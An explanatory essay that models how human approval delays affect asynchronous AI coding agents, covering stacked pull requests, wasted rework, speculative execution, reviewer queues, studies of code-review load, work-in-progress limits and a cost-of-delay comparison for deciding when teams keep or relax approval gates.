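The agent could instead use stacked pull requests to start the search service while the catalog is still waiting for approval. Each pull request in a stack proposes its changes on top of the one below it, instead of on top of the main code, so a reviewer sees only what that pull request adds. GitHub began offering built-in support in July 2026, and its *Stacked pull requests are now in public preview* (2026) says people can review different layers of a stack in parallel without blocking further work.

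If the agent builds all five layers without stopping, and a reviewer approves the whole stack four hours later, the project takes

$$ka + W = 5 + 4 = 9 \text{ hours}$$

instead of 25. The approval gate is still there, because the layers merge from the bottom up and each one still has to meet the repository's requirements.

The risk is that the reviewer wants changes near the bottom of the stack. In GitHub's product search example, an automated review finds two problems in the catalog. After the agent fixes them, GitHub won't merge the stack until someone rebases the three layers above, and rebasing can cause merge conflicts. All the checks then run again.

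Correcting a typo in the catalog doesn't affect the other layers. But if the catalog lists one price per product and the reviewer wants a price for each size, the search service, assistant, cards and buy button may all need new code. GitHub's *Stack AI-generated code in pull requests* warns that a mistake in the bottom layer spreads to every branch above it, and advises developers to review that layer before building on it.

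### How much work will be wasted?

Let $p$ be the chance that someone approves a piece of work without a material change, meaning a change that forces the agent to redo what it built on top. The expected waste is

$$(1-p) \times \text{cost of the dependent work}$$

The value of $p$ varies widely between gates. Claude Code users and Choi and Joshi's simulated customers both approve more than 90% of requests for a single action. The rate is lower for pull requests. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects accepted 83.8% of agents' pull requests, and that 54.9% of the merged ones had only one commit, so nobody revised them. Together, these figures mean that 46% of agents' pull requests were accepted without revision.

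That estimate of $p$ is probably too low, since an extra commit might only correct a comment. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) inspected 364 merged requests and found that 79% had no visible feedback loop and no commits from a reviewer. Merged requests from Copilot needed human help far more often (29 of 49) than those from Codex (1 of 167).

Some work is never approved. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that projects merged 40% of performance fixes by agents and 79% of those by people. A request can fail for reasons other than its code. In the open-source project crewAI, the agent Devin proposed deleting two lines and closed its request after eight days without an approval. Four weeks later a developer proposed the same deletion, got approval in seven minutes and merged it seven minutes after that. So $p$ also depends on who is asking and whether anyone is paying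 attention.

In the product search, four one-hour layers depend on the catalog. With a high $p$ of 95%, the expected waste from building them early is $0.05 \times 4 = 0.2$ hours of agent work, or 12 minutes. With a low $p$ of 46%, it is $0.54 \times 4 = 2.2$ hours.

The other layers can also need changes. If the reviewer rejects the second layer, the agent has to rebuild three. If she rejects the third, it has to rebuild two. Adding these up gives an expected waste for the whole stack of

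$$(1-p) \times a \times \frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

This assumes that the reviewer starts at the bottom layer and stops at the first material problem, that the agent then rebuilds everything above it, and that each corrected layer passes its second review.

| Layers in the stack | Hours wasted at $p$ = 95% | Hours wasted at $p$ = 46% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5.4 |
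| 10 | 2.3 | 24 |

Doubling the number of layers from five to ten makes the waste 4.5 times as large. In the low case, a five-layer stack wastes more agent time than the five hours it takes to build the project once.

Even so, the stack finishes sooner. A blocked agent also has to correct rejected work and wait for another decision. If each correction takes an hour, the average time to finish all five steps is:

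| | $p$ = 95% | $p$ = 46% |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for approval after every step | 26 hours | 39 hours |
| Build the whole stack first | 11 hours | 28 hours |

Building the stack saves four rounds of waiting, or 16 hours, whatever the value of $p$. Rebuilding uses up half an hour of that saving in the high case and 5.4 hours in the low case. By the same formulas, with $p$ at 46%, a stack would need 15 layers before rebuilding took longer than the waiting the stack saved.

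In practice the limit is much lower because people have to follow the stack. InfoQ (2026) quotes a limit of three or four pull requests, beyond which the effort of tracking dependencies starts to outweigh the benefits for review. A team might therefore split a long chain into two short stacks with an approval between them.

### Can agents guess what a person will decide?

Working ahead on a guess is called speculative execution. The idea comes from computer processors, which predict the instructions a program will need next, run them early and discard the results if the prediction was wrong. Researchers have tried it with agents since at least 2024, mostly to reduce the time agents spend waiting for tools.

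*Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) treats a human reply as one more slow response that a fast model can guess. In one experiment, the model guessed what a simulated shopper would ask next and looked up the relevant records in advance. It predicted 22–38% of the necessary lookups correctly. A cheap model took 2–3 seconds to guess, while the researchers estimated that a customer would take about 30 seconds to type. In chess, three guesses at the opponent's move included the right one 55% of the time and shortened games by about 20%.

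Neither experiment involved approval. A shopper can ask for almost anything, whereas an approver usually says yes, so guessing an approval should be much easier. But approvals take longer, which gives the agent more time to build on a wrong guess. In Ye and colleagues' analysis of a program that keeps guessing further ahead, wasted work is proportional to

$$(1-p)(r-1)$$

where $r$ is the number of guessed steps that fit into one wait. For a tool call that lasts as long as two steps, $r-1$ is 1. For a four-hour approval and ten-minute steps it is 23.

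*Speculate with Memory* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also lists delays in user input among the waits that guessing could hide. The researchers let the guessing model learn from earlier tasks, which raised its accuracy on τ²-bench from 12.7% to 19.9%. They counted a guess as correct only if it matched the agent's next action exactly. They replayed recorded conversations, so no person was waiting or deciding.

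*Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment most like an approval gate, with a large language model as the reviewer. A small model looks things up freely but stops before its first action that would change anything. The large model then reads the steps so far, keeps those before the first mistake and corrects the mistake. It discards all later steps, even those that look fine, because they rest on a false premise.

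On airline tasks, the pair succeeded as often as the large model alone, 86% of the time, and took 41% as long. On retail tasks, it succeeded 87.7% of the time, compared with 88.6% for the large model alone, and took 54% as long. Also holding the agent's replies for review, or reviewing its lookups, made retail tasks take 2.5 to 3 times as long and lowered the success rate. Success fell to 82.5% when the large model accepted only steps that exactly matched its own choice and rejected other sensible ones.

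Guessing can do damage when it is implemented badly. When Wang and colleagues adapted the released code for *Speculative Actions* to the same benchmark, success fell to 72% on airline tasks and 48.5% on retail tasks. The code ran live calls and did not check guesses, although the method requires that a wrong guess have no lasting effect.

The other recent systems speculate on tools rather than on people's decisions. *AOSpec* (2026) guesses the agent's next action and its result, and uses sandboxes that can undo changes to files and processes if a guess is wrong. *TomasuLLM* (2026) runs guessed actions in private copies of the files and makes the results visible only after checking them in order. *IdleSpec* (2026) drafts possible plans while a tool runs. In *Interactive Speculative Planning* (2024), a person can step in to correct the plan, but a stronger agent checks the guesses.

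These experiments show that agents can work ahead safely when their actions are reversible, but they don't measure how well this works when an agent is waiting for human approval. *Speculate While You Reason* (2026) lists human confirmation among the safeguards that speculation would need before an agent could change anything outside its sandbox. An agent waiting for permission to issue a refund can't issue it early, but it can draft the email to the customer and prepare the entry in the accounts, then delete both if the answer is no.

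### One mistaken assumption, twenty pull requests

The waste so far came from one chain of work. Agents on separate tasks can also share a mistake, for example because they all follow the same instructions. Suppose a team's instructions say that the prices in the shop's catalog include sales tax, when in fact they don't. Each agent finishes a pull request every hour, hands it over and starts another. The number built on the mistake before anyone reviews the first one is:

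| First review after | 5 agents | 25 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 | 25 |
| 4 hours | 20 | 100 |
| 16 hours | 80 | 400 |

Each extra hour of approval delay adds one flawed pull request per agent, so five agents produce five more and 25 agents produce 25 more. Because these tasks don't depend on one another, the critical path doesn't show the problem.

Blocking leaves agents idle, but it also limits how far a mistake can spread. If each agent stops after its first task, five agents can produce at most five flawed pull requests, however long the review takes.

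A shared mistake doesn't necessarily increase the average waste. If the instructions have a 5% chance of being wrong, the expected loss after four hours is one pull request out of 20, the same as if each pull request had its own 5% chance of error. But with shared instructions, the team usually loses nothing and occasionally loses all 20. Reviewing one pull request early is especially valuable because it can reveal a problem in all the others. If a reviewer spends 20 minutes on the first one after an hour instead of after four and notices the tax error, she prevents 15 flawed pull requests.

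It is harder to say how often this happens. GitHub's warning about the bottom layer of a stack is general advice and cites no real case. Xu and colleagues found that when agents' pull requests in a repository overlap, they nearly always come from the same product. Those agents may well share a model and instructions, so they could plausibly make the same mistakes, but the study counted merge conflicts, not shared mistakes.

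### Is redoing the work cheap?

A defender of parallel agents could argue that none of this waste matters, because an agent can redo an hour's work for a few dollars. Lopopolo's team applied similar reasoning when it judged that waiting was more wasteful than making corrections.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) looked at who wrote the commits added to agents' pull requests before they merged. For requests that fixed earlier problems, agents wrote an average of 87.4% of these commits, and in 76.4% of the requests they wrote all of them.

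The cost of reading the work again is separate. Suppose that an hour of agent work costs \$5 in tokens, and that a reviewer who earns \$60 an hour needs 20 minutes for each layer. Both figures are only illustrative. For the five-layer stack, the expected cost of rebuilding is:

| | $p$ = 95% | $p$ = 46% |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens to rebuild the discarded layers | \$2.50 | \$27 |
| Time spent reading discarded layers, if people review all layers at once | \$10 | \$108 |
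| The same, if one person starts at the bottom and stops at the first material problem | \$0 | \$0 |

Under these assumptions, reviewing everything at once costs four times as much as the tokens. The two costs would be equal if a layer took only five minutes to read. A single reviewer who works from the bottom up avoids the duplicated reading because she never sees the layers that the agent discards. GitHub recommends starting at the bottom when the layers depend closely on one another, although its stacks also allow parallel review.

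The same applies to the tax mistake. If the reviewer spots it in the first pull request, correcting all 20 costs about \$100 in tokens, even if the agents start each one from scratch, and she has to reread only one. If she approves ten before she notices the mistake, she has to reread all ten, which takes 3 hours and 20 minutes and costs \$200. Rework costs less in the first case mainly because she hadn't yet reviewed the other 19.

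People also spend time telling agents what to redo. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that about 26% of human review comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on pull requests by people. Among the agents' pull requests that had a recorded review, 58% had comments only from agents and 8% only from people. Review by another agent costs little, but it doesn't replace human approval where the team requires it.

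Data on code review suggests that human attention is already scarce. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites figures on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that sells tools for measuring developers' work. Between the periods of lowest and highest AI use, the median time a pull request spent in review rose by 441.5%, and the number merged without review rose by 31.3%. The figures don't separate first reviews from repeat ones, so they don't show how much of the increase in review time comes from rework.

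These approval and review rates all come from pull requests in software projects, where an agent can usually discard a branch and start again. Outside software, rework can involve more people. If an agent drafts five supplier contracts from an unapproved template, the drafts are easy to delete. But once the suppliers' lawyers have read them, correcting the template means asking five companies to read their contracts again.

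## Does running more agents lengthen the wait?

The calculations so far use a fixed approval delay, however many agents are running. That is realistic if the delay comes from a reviewer's habits, such as opening requests only after lunch. But when a team adds agents, the same people usually review the extra requests, and each request waits for the ones ahead of it.

### One reviewer with a queue

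Suppose one person decides all the requests and needs 48 minutes for each on average, so her capacity $\mu$ is 1.25 decisions an hour. Requests arrive at an average rate of $\lambda$ an hour. A new request finds $L$ others awaiting a decision on average, including the one she is reading. She needs an average of $1/\mu$ hours for each of those and another $1/\mu$ for the new one, so the approval delay is

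$$W = \frac{L+1}{\mu}$$

By Little's law, $L = \lambda W$. Substituting this gives

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

At one request an hour, the average delay is $1/(1.25-1) = 4$ hours, the same as in the original example, although she spends only 48 minutes on each request. With 20% more requests, or 1.2 an hour, the delay is five times as long, at 20 hours. At 1.25 requests an hour, the queue has no stable length, so the average wait keeps growing.

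Now suppose that each agent works on a task for five hours, hands it over and starts the next one:

| Agents | Requests per hour | Reviewer busy | Average delay | Requests awaiting a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 32% of the time | 1.2 hours | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 64% | 2.2 hours | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 80% | 4 hours | 4 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 96% | 20 hours | 24 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 100% | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

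A team that adds agents one at a time gets little warning before the wait rises sharply. Going from two agents to four adds an hour to every agent's wait, while adding a sixth agent adds 16 hours. With seven agents, the backlog grows by about six requests in a 40-hour week.

The formula rests on several assumptions:

- Requests arrive at random, not at regular intervals.
- Decision times vary a lot. Most are shorter than 48 minutes, and a few are much longer.
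- The reviewer works on requests whenever there are any, at the same pace however many are waiting.
- Nobody withdraws a request, and agents keep starting tasks however long the queue gets.

Randomness causes most of the four-hour delay. If requests arrived exactly an hour apart and each took exactly 48 minutes, no request would wait for another, and the delay would be 48 minutes. If only the arrivals were random, the average delay would be 2.4 hours. The limit of 1.25 requests an hour applies in every case. A queue close to that limit takes a long time to reach its long-run average, so a team might not see the full 20-hour average delay for months after adding the sixth agent.

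The table covers only the reviewer's working hours, which matters if the agents also run at night. She can make ten decisions in an eight-hour day. An agent that works around the clock on five-hour tasks sends 4.8 requests a day, so two agents nearly fill her day and three send more requests than she can keep up with.

### If the agents block

Blocked agents send no new requests, so the queue can never be longer than the number of agents. With the same reviewer and the same five-hour tasks, the averages are:

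| Blocked agents | Tasks completed per hour | Average delay | Agents standing idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.78 | 1.4 hours | 1.1 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 2.0 hours | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.19 | 3.4 hours | 4.1 |
| 20 | 1.25 | 11 hours | 13.8 |
| 40 | 1.25 | 27 hours | 33.8 |

Seven agents no longer overwhelm the reviewer, because two are usually waiting and produce nothing. But 20 agents keep her busy all the time. Each agent beyond 20 adds 48 minutes to the average wait without increasing the number of completed tasks.

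The earlier estimate that 17 agents could make up for a 16-hour delay holds if the reviewer is away overnight and quickly clears everything that has arrived when she returns. If the delay comes from work queuing for a busy reviewer, adding agents makes it longer.

### A company that doubled its output

The formula applies to anyone who approves requests one at a time, including the clinic manager who orders air filters, but the field evidence comes from software.

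He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not account for all of this increase. The researchers compared developers before and after they started using AI, and with colleagues in the same months, and their main estimate of the gain was 1.46 times. Reviewers had to handle the full increase, whatever caused it. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer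 roughly doubled.

By the queue formula, a reviewer takes three times as long to answer when her load doubles from 40% to 80% of her capacity. If her load starts above 50%, she can't keep up after it doubles unless she works faster or someone takes requests away from her.

At this company, waits grew longer and careful review became less common. He and colleagues measured the time within which 90% of merged pull requests went from first commit to merge. It rose through 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours, then fell in early 2026 because more changes bypassed careful review. The share of pull requests reviewed by any person dropped from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a human reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%. For merged pull requests with such a comment, the 90% time rose from about 63 hours before the increase to a peak of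 114, and it was still around 73 hours in 2026.

Among the people who still reviewed, the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. People under pressure read less, so the formula, which treats review capacity as fixed, overestimates the length of the queue.

It is hard to tell what the company lost by this. The share of pull requests that merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes dropped slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But the merge rate is weak evidence of quality once approval has become more lenient, and counting reversals misses defects that nobody has noticed yet.

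The study also covers one company with unusually favorable conditions, and its developers chose when to start using AI. Most used Cursor and Claude Code, and the company's own agents arrived only near the end. The study therefore shows more about how an increase in pull requests affects reviewers than about the effects of asynchronous agents in particular.

### Does an AI reviewer solve the problem?

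If AI reviewers took over enough of the reading, human capacity could rise along with the number of agents. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of 2,590 developers, gives this little support so far. Of the respondents, 82% had used AI for review themselves, and most of those used it at least half the time. The researchers tested whether using AI for review, or seeing its comments, was associated with less difficulty handling the volume of reviews, and concluded that AI review had not eliminated the problem. But people with the heaviest loads may be the most likely to turn to AI, so a survey like this could miss a real benefit.

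AI-written code can also take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. If each round takes the same time, our reviewer's capacity falls from 1.25 decisions an hour to 1.12. At one request an hour, the average delay then rises from 4 hours to 8.5. A study by He and colleagues found no increase in the number of rounds. But AI-written pull requests still took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge than others by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size.

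### Longer reviews, shorter projects

Fiona Chen and James Stratton, two economists at Harvard, found longer reviews across many companies. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, the average time to review and merge a pull request rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, or 49%, as developers adopted AI. Pull requests rose by 23% and comments on each one by 35%, with no statistically significant increase in completed software. (The article's opening summary gives 49% as the increase in comments, but the two figures in days show that it belongs to the review time.)

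Under the queue formula, 23% more requests would lengthen the wait by 49% if reviewers had been working at 59% of capacity beforehand. This only checks that the numbers are plausible. Capacity probably changed too, since the share of employees who review code rose by 14%. A week-long review also includes days the author spent making corrections.

The data came from Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, and covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. In a related analysis, Chen and Stratton date a company's adoption of AI from its first business license for GitHub Copilot or Cursor, which they describe as interactive tools. If the main study does the same, it mostly measures developers working alongside AI rather than agents working in the background.

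Jellyfish gives a more positive reading of its own data, saying that pull requests are moving faster and cycle times are getting shorter. Cycle time runs from the start of coding to merging or delivery, depending on who measures it. Platform Engineering's *AI benchmarks* (2026) reports on a Jellyfish analysis of 20 million pull requests, in which teams with high AI adoption had about twice the throughput and 24% shorter cycle times.

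These findings can both be true because cycle time includes coding. If coding shrinks from eight days to two while review grows from seven days to ten, the whole cycle falls from 15 days to 12, even though a larger share of it is spent waiting. It is also possible that well-run teams adopt AI earlier and would have been faster anyway.

### Do reviewers leave agents' requests until last?

The figure that people quote most often about agents' pull requests, that they wait over five times as long for a reviewer, comes from a vendor. LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) covers 8.1 million pull requests from 4,800 teams, and LinearB sells tools for managing such teams. It gives 75th percentiles, meaning that a quarter of pull requests took longer than the times shown:

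| Pull requests | Wait until a review starts | Review, once started |
|---|---|---|
| Opened by agents | 17.6 hours | 6.4 hours |
| By people with substantial AI help | 8.3 hours | 3.2 hours |
| By people without it | 3.4 hours | 4.2 hours |

On its web page for the same report, LinearB gives the ratio as 4.6 in one place and 5.3 in another. It also says that reviewers finish AI pull requests twice as fast once they start, but the report's own figures show that they finish agents' pull requests more slowly. The comparison doesn't adjust for the larger size of the agents' pull requests, and LinearB warns against inferring causes from it.

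People's own requests got a reviewer within a few hours, so even at face value, the numbers don't show that adding agents slowed everyone down. The numbers fit better with a reviewer who answers her colleagues first. Suppose half of the 1.2 requests an hour come from colleagues and half from agents, and she takes an agent's request only when no colleague is waiting. By standard queueing formulas, colleagues then wait 2.3 hours on average and agents wait 38 hours. The overall average is still 20 hours, but nearly all of the waiting is for agents' requests.

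That may be sensible, since a colleague is more likely to need the answer. Engineering leaders LinearB surveyed gave another reason for hesitating over agents' work: it often lacks the context a reviewer needs, and the developer who submits it sometimes can't explain it.

### Why merge times can look so short

On public GitHub, agents seem to wait less than people. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, among merged pull requests, agents' had a shorter median time to merge than people's in every month it covered. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that every agent it examined had its changes merged faster than people's on average, with Codex the fastest, and suggests that agents' changes may be narrower in scope. Nachuma and Zibran's median of under an hour for Codex is consistent with these findings.

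Some of this speed comes from merging without review. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, more than half of the merged agent pull requests had no review early in the study period. By February 2026 the share had dropped to about 12%, compared with 14% for people's pull requests, yet agents' pull requests still merged faster. Projects also seem to choose which changes can skip review. Those that merged some pull requests without review did so for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of agents' bug fixes.

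This is good evidence that approval can be quick for many agents' changes, at least in public projects. But time to merge is measured only for pull requests that merged. LinearB counts a pull request as accepted if it merges within 30 days, and reports that teams accept 32.7% of AI-generated pull requests, compared with 84.4% of manual ones. If every accepted AI pull request merged within an hour, the median time to merge would be under an hour, even though two thirds of AI pull requests had not merged after a month.

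The gap between agents' and people's merge rates varies by organization. The Finnish trade publication ETN reports on another LinearB data set, which covers 2.7 million pull requests from 253 organizations. The best-performing organizations merged 79% of agents' pull requests within 30 days, compared with 92% of people's. Weaker organizations merged only 37% of agents' pull requests in that time.

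An unmerged pull request isn't necessarily waiting for approval, since a reviewer may have rejected it within minutes. A study of approval delay must therefore measure the time to any decision and include requests that are still open. A request that has been open for 20 days has waited at least that long, and leaving it out makes the delay look shorter.

The average time to merge can fall while the backlog grows. Suppose a team receives ten small and ten large changes a week, and merges the small ones in an hour and the large ones in three days. The average time to merge is 36.5 hours. Agents then double the number of each. The reviewers still merge all the small changes in an hour, but get to only two of the 20 large ones, which still take three days. The average time to merge falls to about 7.5 hours, while 18 large changes a week get no answer.

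The number of agents' requests that end this way is uncertain. LinearB says that many are abandoned because their ownership is unclear, but gives no percentage. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites research that found many AI-generated pull requests with no review. Counts of rejected requests can hide the problem, because a request that closes after a long silence looks much like one that a reviewer turned down. The crewAI request that Devin itself closed is one example.

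### Is review really what holds software back?

Even instant approval might not deliver software sooner if the work then waits somewhere else. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next. The combined effect of autocomplete, interactive agents and asynchronous agents was:

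| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Commits | 180% |
| Pull requests | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

The same paper also gives increases of 741% in lines of code, 65% in pull requests and 20% in releases for interactive agents alone, so these figures don't contradict the table. Combining the 20% gain in releases with a 10% gain from autocomplete gives $1.10 \times 1.20 = 1.32$, or roughly the 30% total. That total excludes asynchronous agents because the researchers didn't calculate their effect on releases. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, explains that such agents can't release software directly. The 30% therefore doesn't show whether work by asynchronous agents eventually leads to more releases.

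Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which AI output and human effort are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If the two have equal weight, which is a simplification for this example, output is

$$Y = \left(\frac{X^{-3} + H^{-3}}{2}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where $X$ is the amount of code and $H$ is human effort, both starting at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. An unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%, because the human effort hasn't changed.

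Human effort in this model includes testing and launching as well as approval, and Demirer and colleagues didn't measure waiting times. Their study therefore supports the idea of a human bottleneck but doesn't show that review is the bottleneck. They also couldn't observe most internal company software, and they caution that their estimates may not apply to other fields.

O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* argues that the real limits on shipping are product decisions, design reviews, quality assurance, compliance, infrastructure and release processes. It cites data on 28 million workflows from CircleCI, a company that runs automated builds and tests, which show heavy activity on branches but flat or declining throughput on the main code. Slow code review could also explain that pattern, because review comes between a branch and the main code. The article also reports a talk in which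 Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code, listed code review, verification and security among her team's new bottlenecks.

LinearB's benchmarks give the deployment argument more support. On teams that LinearB rates as good, a pull request waits 1 to 4 hours for a reviewer and spends 3 to 14 hours in review. After the merge, it takes another 16 to 106 hours to reach users.

A long wait doesn't have to limit throughput, though. If a company releases its software every Friday, an approved change waits half a week on average, whether there are ten changes or a hundred. A four-hour approval delay on Tuesday doesn't affect when the change is released, but the same delay on Friday afternoon can postpone it by a week. Manual testing before release does limit throughput if the tester can handle only eight changes a day. Approving ten a day then moves the queue from the reviewer to the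 tester, and a faster reviewer would make no difference to users.

### Limiting the work in progress

A team can stop a queue from growing by limiting how many changes may await approval at once. When the limit is reached, agents start nothing new until the reviewer decides something. With the reviewer from the start of this section, and agents that pause their work whenever the queue is full, the averages are:

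| Limit on waiting requests | 6 agents: delay | 6 agents: decisions per hour | 7 agents: delay | 7 agents: decisions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 hours | 1.02 | 2.6 hours | 1.10 |
| 10 | 4.1 hours | 1.11 | 5.1 hours | 1.19 |
| 20 | 7.3 hours | 1.16 | 11.2 hours | 1.23 |
| None | 20 hours | 1.20 | Keeps growing | 1.25 |

With six agents, a limit of ten cuts the delay from 20 hours to about four but reduces output by 7%. Output falls because the reviewer runs out of requests more often when the queue is shorter. A limit of five shortens the delay further but reduces output by 15%. However many agents the team adds, a limit of ten keeps the average delay below eight hours, the time the reviewer needs for ten decisions.

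The limit doesn't make the reviewer any faster. If people ask for more than she can approve, the excess waits on a list of tasks that no agent has started, and the person who asked for the last item may not get it any sooner. But an unstarted task causes much less trouble while it waits. It needs no sandbox, it can't conflict with other changes, and the agent will read the current code when it begins. The team can also cancel it without throwing away any work.

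The limit leaves agents idle some of the time, which looks wasteful to a manager who has paid for them. A developer who wants to start ten tasks before going home may be allowed only three. Urgent repairs need an exception, or they wait behind routine work. Stacked pull requests also need their own rule. If each layer counts separately, a five-layer stack takes up half of a limit of ten, and two such stacks leave no room for anyone else's work.

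Open-source projects face a harder version of this problem, because strangers can send them as many pull requests as they like. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* cites GitHub's figure that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026. Maintainers can limit how many open pull requests someone without write access may have, or turn pull requests off altogether. Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from contributors no maintainer has vouched for. These rules protect reviewers but also turn away some useful fixes from newcomers.

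Another weakness of counting pull requests is that it rewards bigger ones. An agent with only one place left in the queue can combine three changes into a single pull request and stay within the limit, but the reviewer has just as much to read and may find it harder to follow. A team could instead limit the estimated reading time, for example to eight hours per reviewer, so that a two-line fix uses less of the limit than a 400-line feature.

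## When are these costs large enough to change how approval works?

A team that finds its agents waiting can answer their requests sooner, let them act before anyone has read the request, or put up with the delay. The choice depends on how the cost of waiting compares with the harm that approval prevents. For a single request that waits $W$ hours, the delay costs

$$C(W) = hW + s + p(W)R + V(W)$$

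- $h$ is the holding cost per hour, for things like a running sandbox.
- $s$ is the one-time cost to resume, mostly the tokens for reloading the conversation.
- $p(W)$ is the chance that a conflict or an outdated fact has spoiled the proposal by then, and $R$ is the cost of repairing it.
- $V(W)$ is the value lost by delivering later.

The expression leaves out the reviewer's reading time, because she has to read the request however long it has waited. It also leaves out the roughly ten minutes she needs to get back into a task, because answering at once interrupts something else.

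### The value of an earlier finish

The last term comes from Don Reinertsen's work on product development. According to O'Reilly's *Cost of Delay*, he uses "cost of delay" to mean the income a company loses if a project is a month late.

In an interview with the Swedish company Softhouse, Reinertsen describes the cost of delay as the value of time on a project's critical path. If finishing a week earlier is worth \$25,000 to a company, it would gain by paying \$500 for faster shipping or \$10,000 for a consultant to save that week. The cost of delay is \$25,000 whichever option it chooses.

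A delay off the critical path, such as a short wait for the product search's help page, has no cost in this sense. Every later step had to wait for the catalog, so delaying the catalog has the same cost as delaying the whole product search.

Reinertsen says that when members of the same team guess the cost of a delay, their guesses typically differ by a factor of 50. He therefore recommends calculating the cost, which he says takes less time than people expect.

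### Three requests, from ten minutes to ten days

The first request is a small dependency update (a new version of a library that the program uses) in a repository where people merge one change a day. The second is a large feature in a repository with 50 merges a day, and it will go out with the weekly release in seven days. The third is the clinic's order for 200 air filters, which a program sends after approval without checking whether anything has changed.

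| | Dependency update | Large feature | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to resume | \$0.14 | \$0.72 | \$0.10 |
| Chance of a conflict or outdated fact after 1 day | 0.3% | 14% | 86% |
| Cost of repair | \$6 | \$200 | \$500 |
| Value lost by late delivery | \$0.10 a day | \$700 if it misses the release | None within 10 days |

Only the costs to resume use real prices, which are Anthropic's for reloading an expired session on Claude Opus 5.5. The session lengths of 30,000, 150,000 and 20,000 tokens are assumptions, as are all the other inputs. The conflict risks use the earlier illustrative figure of 0.3% per merged change, and the purchase has one important change every 12 hours on average. Repairing the feature takes \$20 of tokens and three hours of a developer's time, at \$60 an hour, to check the result and reread the code. The \$500 for the purchase is an average over cases such as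 a higher price or a duplicate order. The clinic has enough filters for two weeks, so it doesn't mind when they arrive.

The holding cost is zero because each agent's sandbox is suspended. The totals, with the largest term in each, are:

| | 10 minutes | 4 hours | 1 day | 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency update | \$0.14 (resuming) | \$0.16 (resuming) | \$0.26 (resuming) | \$1.32 (late delivery) |
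| Large feature | \$0.93 (resuming) | \$5.73 (repair) | \$29 (repair) | \$857 (late delivery) |
| Purchase | \$7 (repair) | \$142 (repair) | \$432 (repair) | \$500 (repair) |

A ten-day wait for approval of the dependency update costs about as much as 80 seconds of a developer's time, while a ten-minute wait for approval of the purchase costs more than that. For the feature, merge conflicts matter most until it misses the release, after which the lost week outweighs everything else combined.

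Slightly different circumstances would change some of these results. If the company released each feature as soon as someone approved it, and each were worth \$100 a day, late delivery would cost more than conflicts at every wait in the table. If the same dependency update closed a security hole with an expected loss of \$500 a day, a four-hour wait would cost \$83 and a ten-day wait \$5,000. If the update's sandbox kept running at E2B's default rate, ten days would add \$26, far more than the other costs of that request.

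The inputs that matter most are how fast the risk of conflicts grows with each day of waiting and how much a typical repair costs, and both are uncertain. Providers publish exact token and sandbox prices, but these rarely decide the total. Ogenrwot and Businge measured how many of agents' pull requests have conflicts, but not how fast the risk grows, so a team would have to estimate that and the repair cost from its own history.

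The totals can still help a team decide which requests deserve a quick answer. An answer after ten minutes instead of four hours saves \$135 on the purchase, \$4.80 on the feature and 2 cents on the dependency update. If breaking off other work loses the approver ten minutes, worth \$10, only the purchase justifies an interruption to avoid the four-hour wait. The feature justifies one only if it would otherwise wait more than about eight hours, and the routine dependency update doesn't justify one even to avoid a ten-day wait.

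### Acting first and correcting later

A team could also let the agent act without waiting. Let $e$ be the chance that the reviewer would have stopped a harmful error, and $D$ the extra damage the error does because it takes effect before anyone finds it. Acting first is then cheaper on average if

$$C(W) > e \times D$$

With a one-day wait and a 5% chance of such an error, the large feature should merge before approval if the extra damage would average less than about \$580. For the purchase, with a four-hour wait, the limit is about \$2,800. An unwanted \$9,000 order that the supplier won't take back exceeds that limit, so the clinic should keep the approval even though a four-hour wait costs it 25 times as much as it costs the software team.

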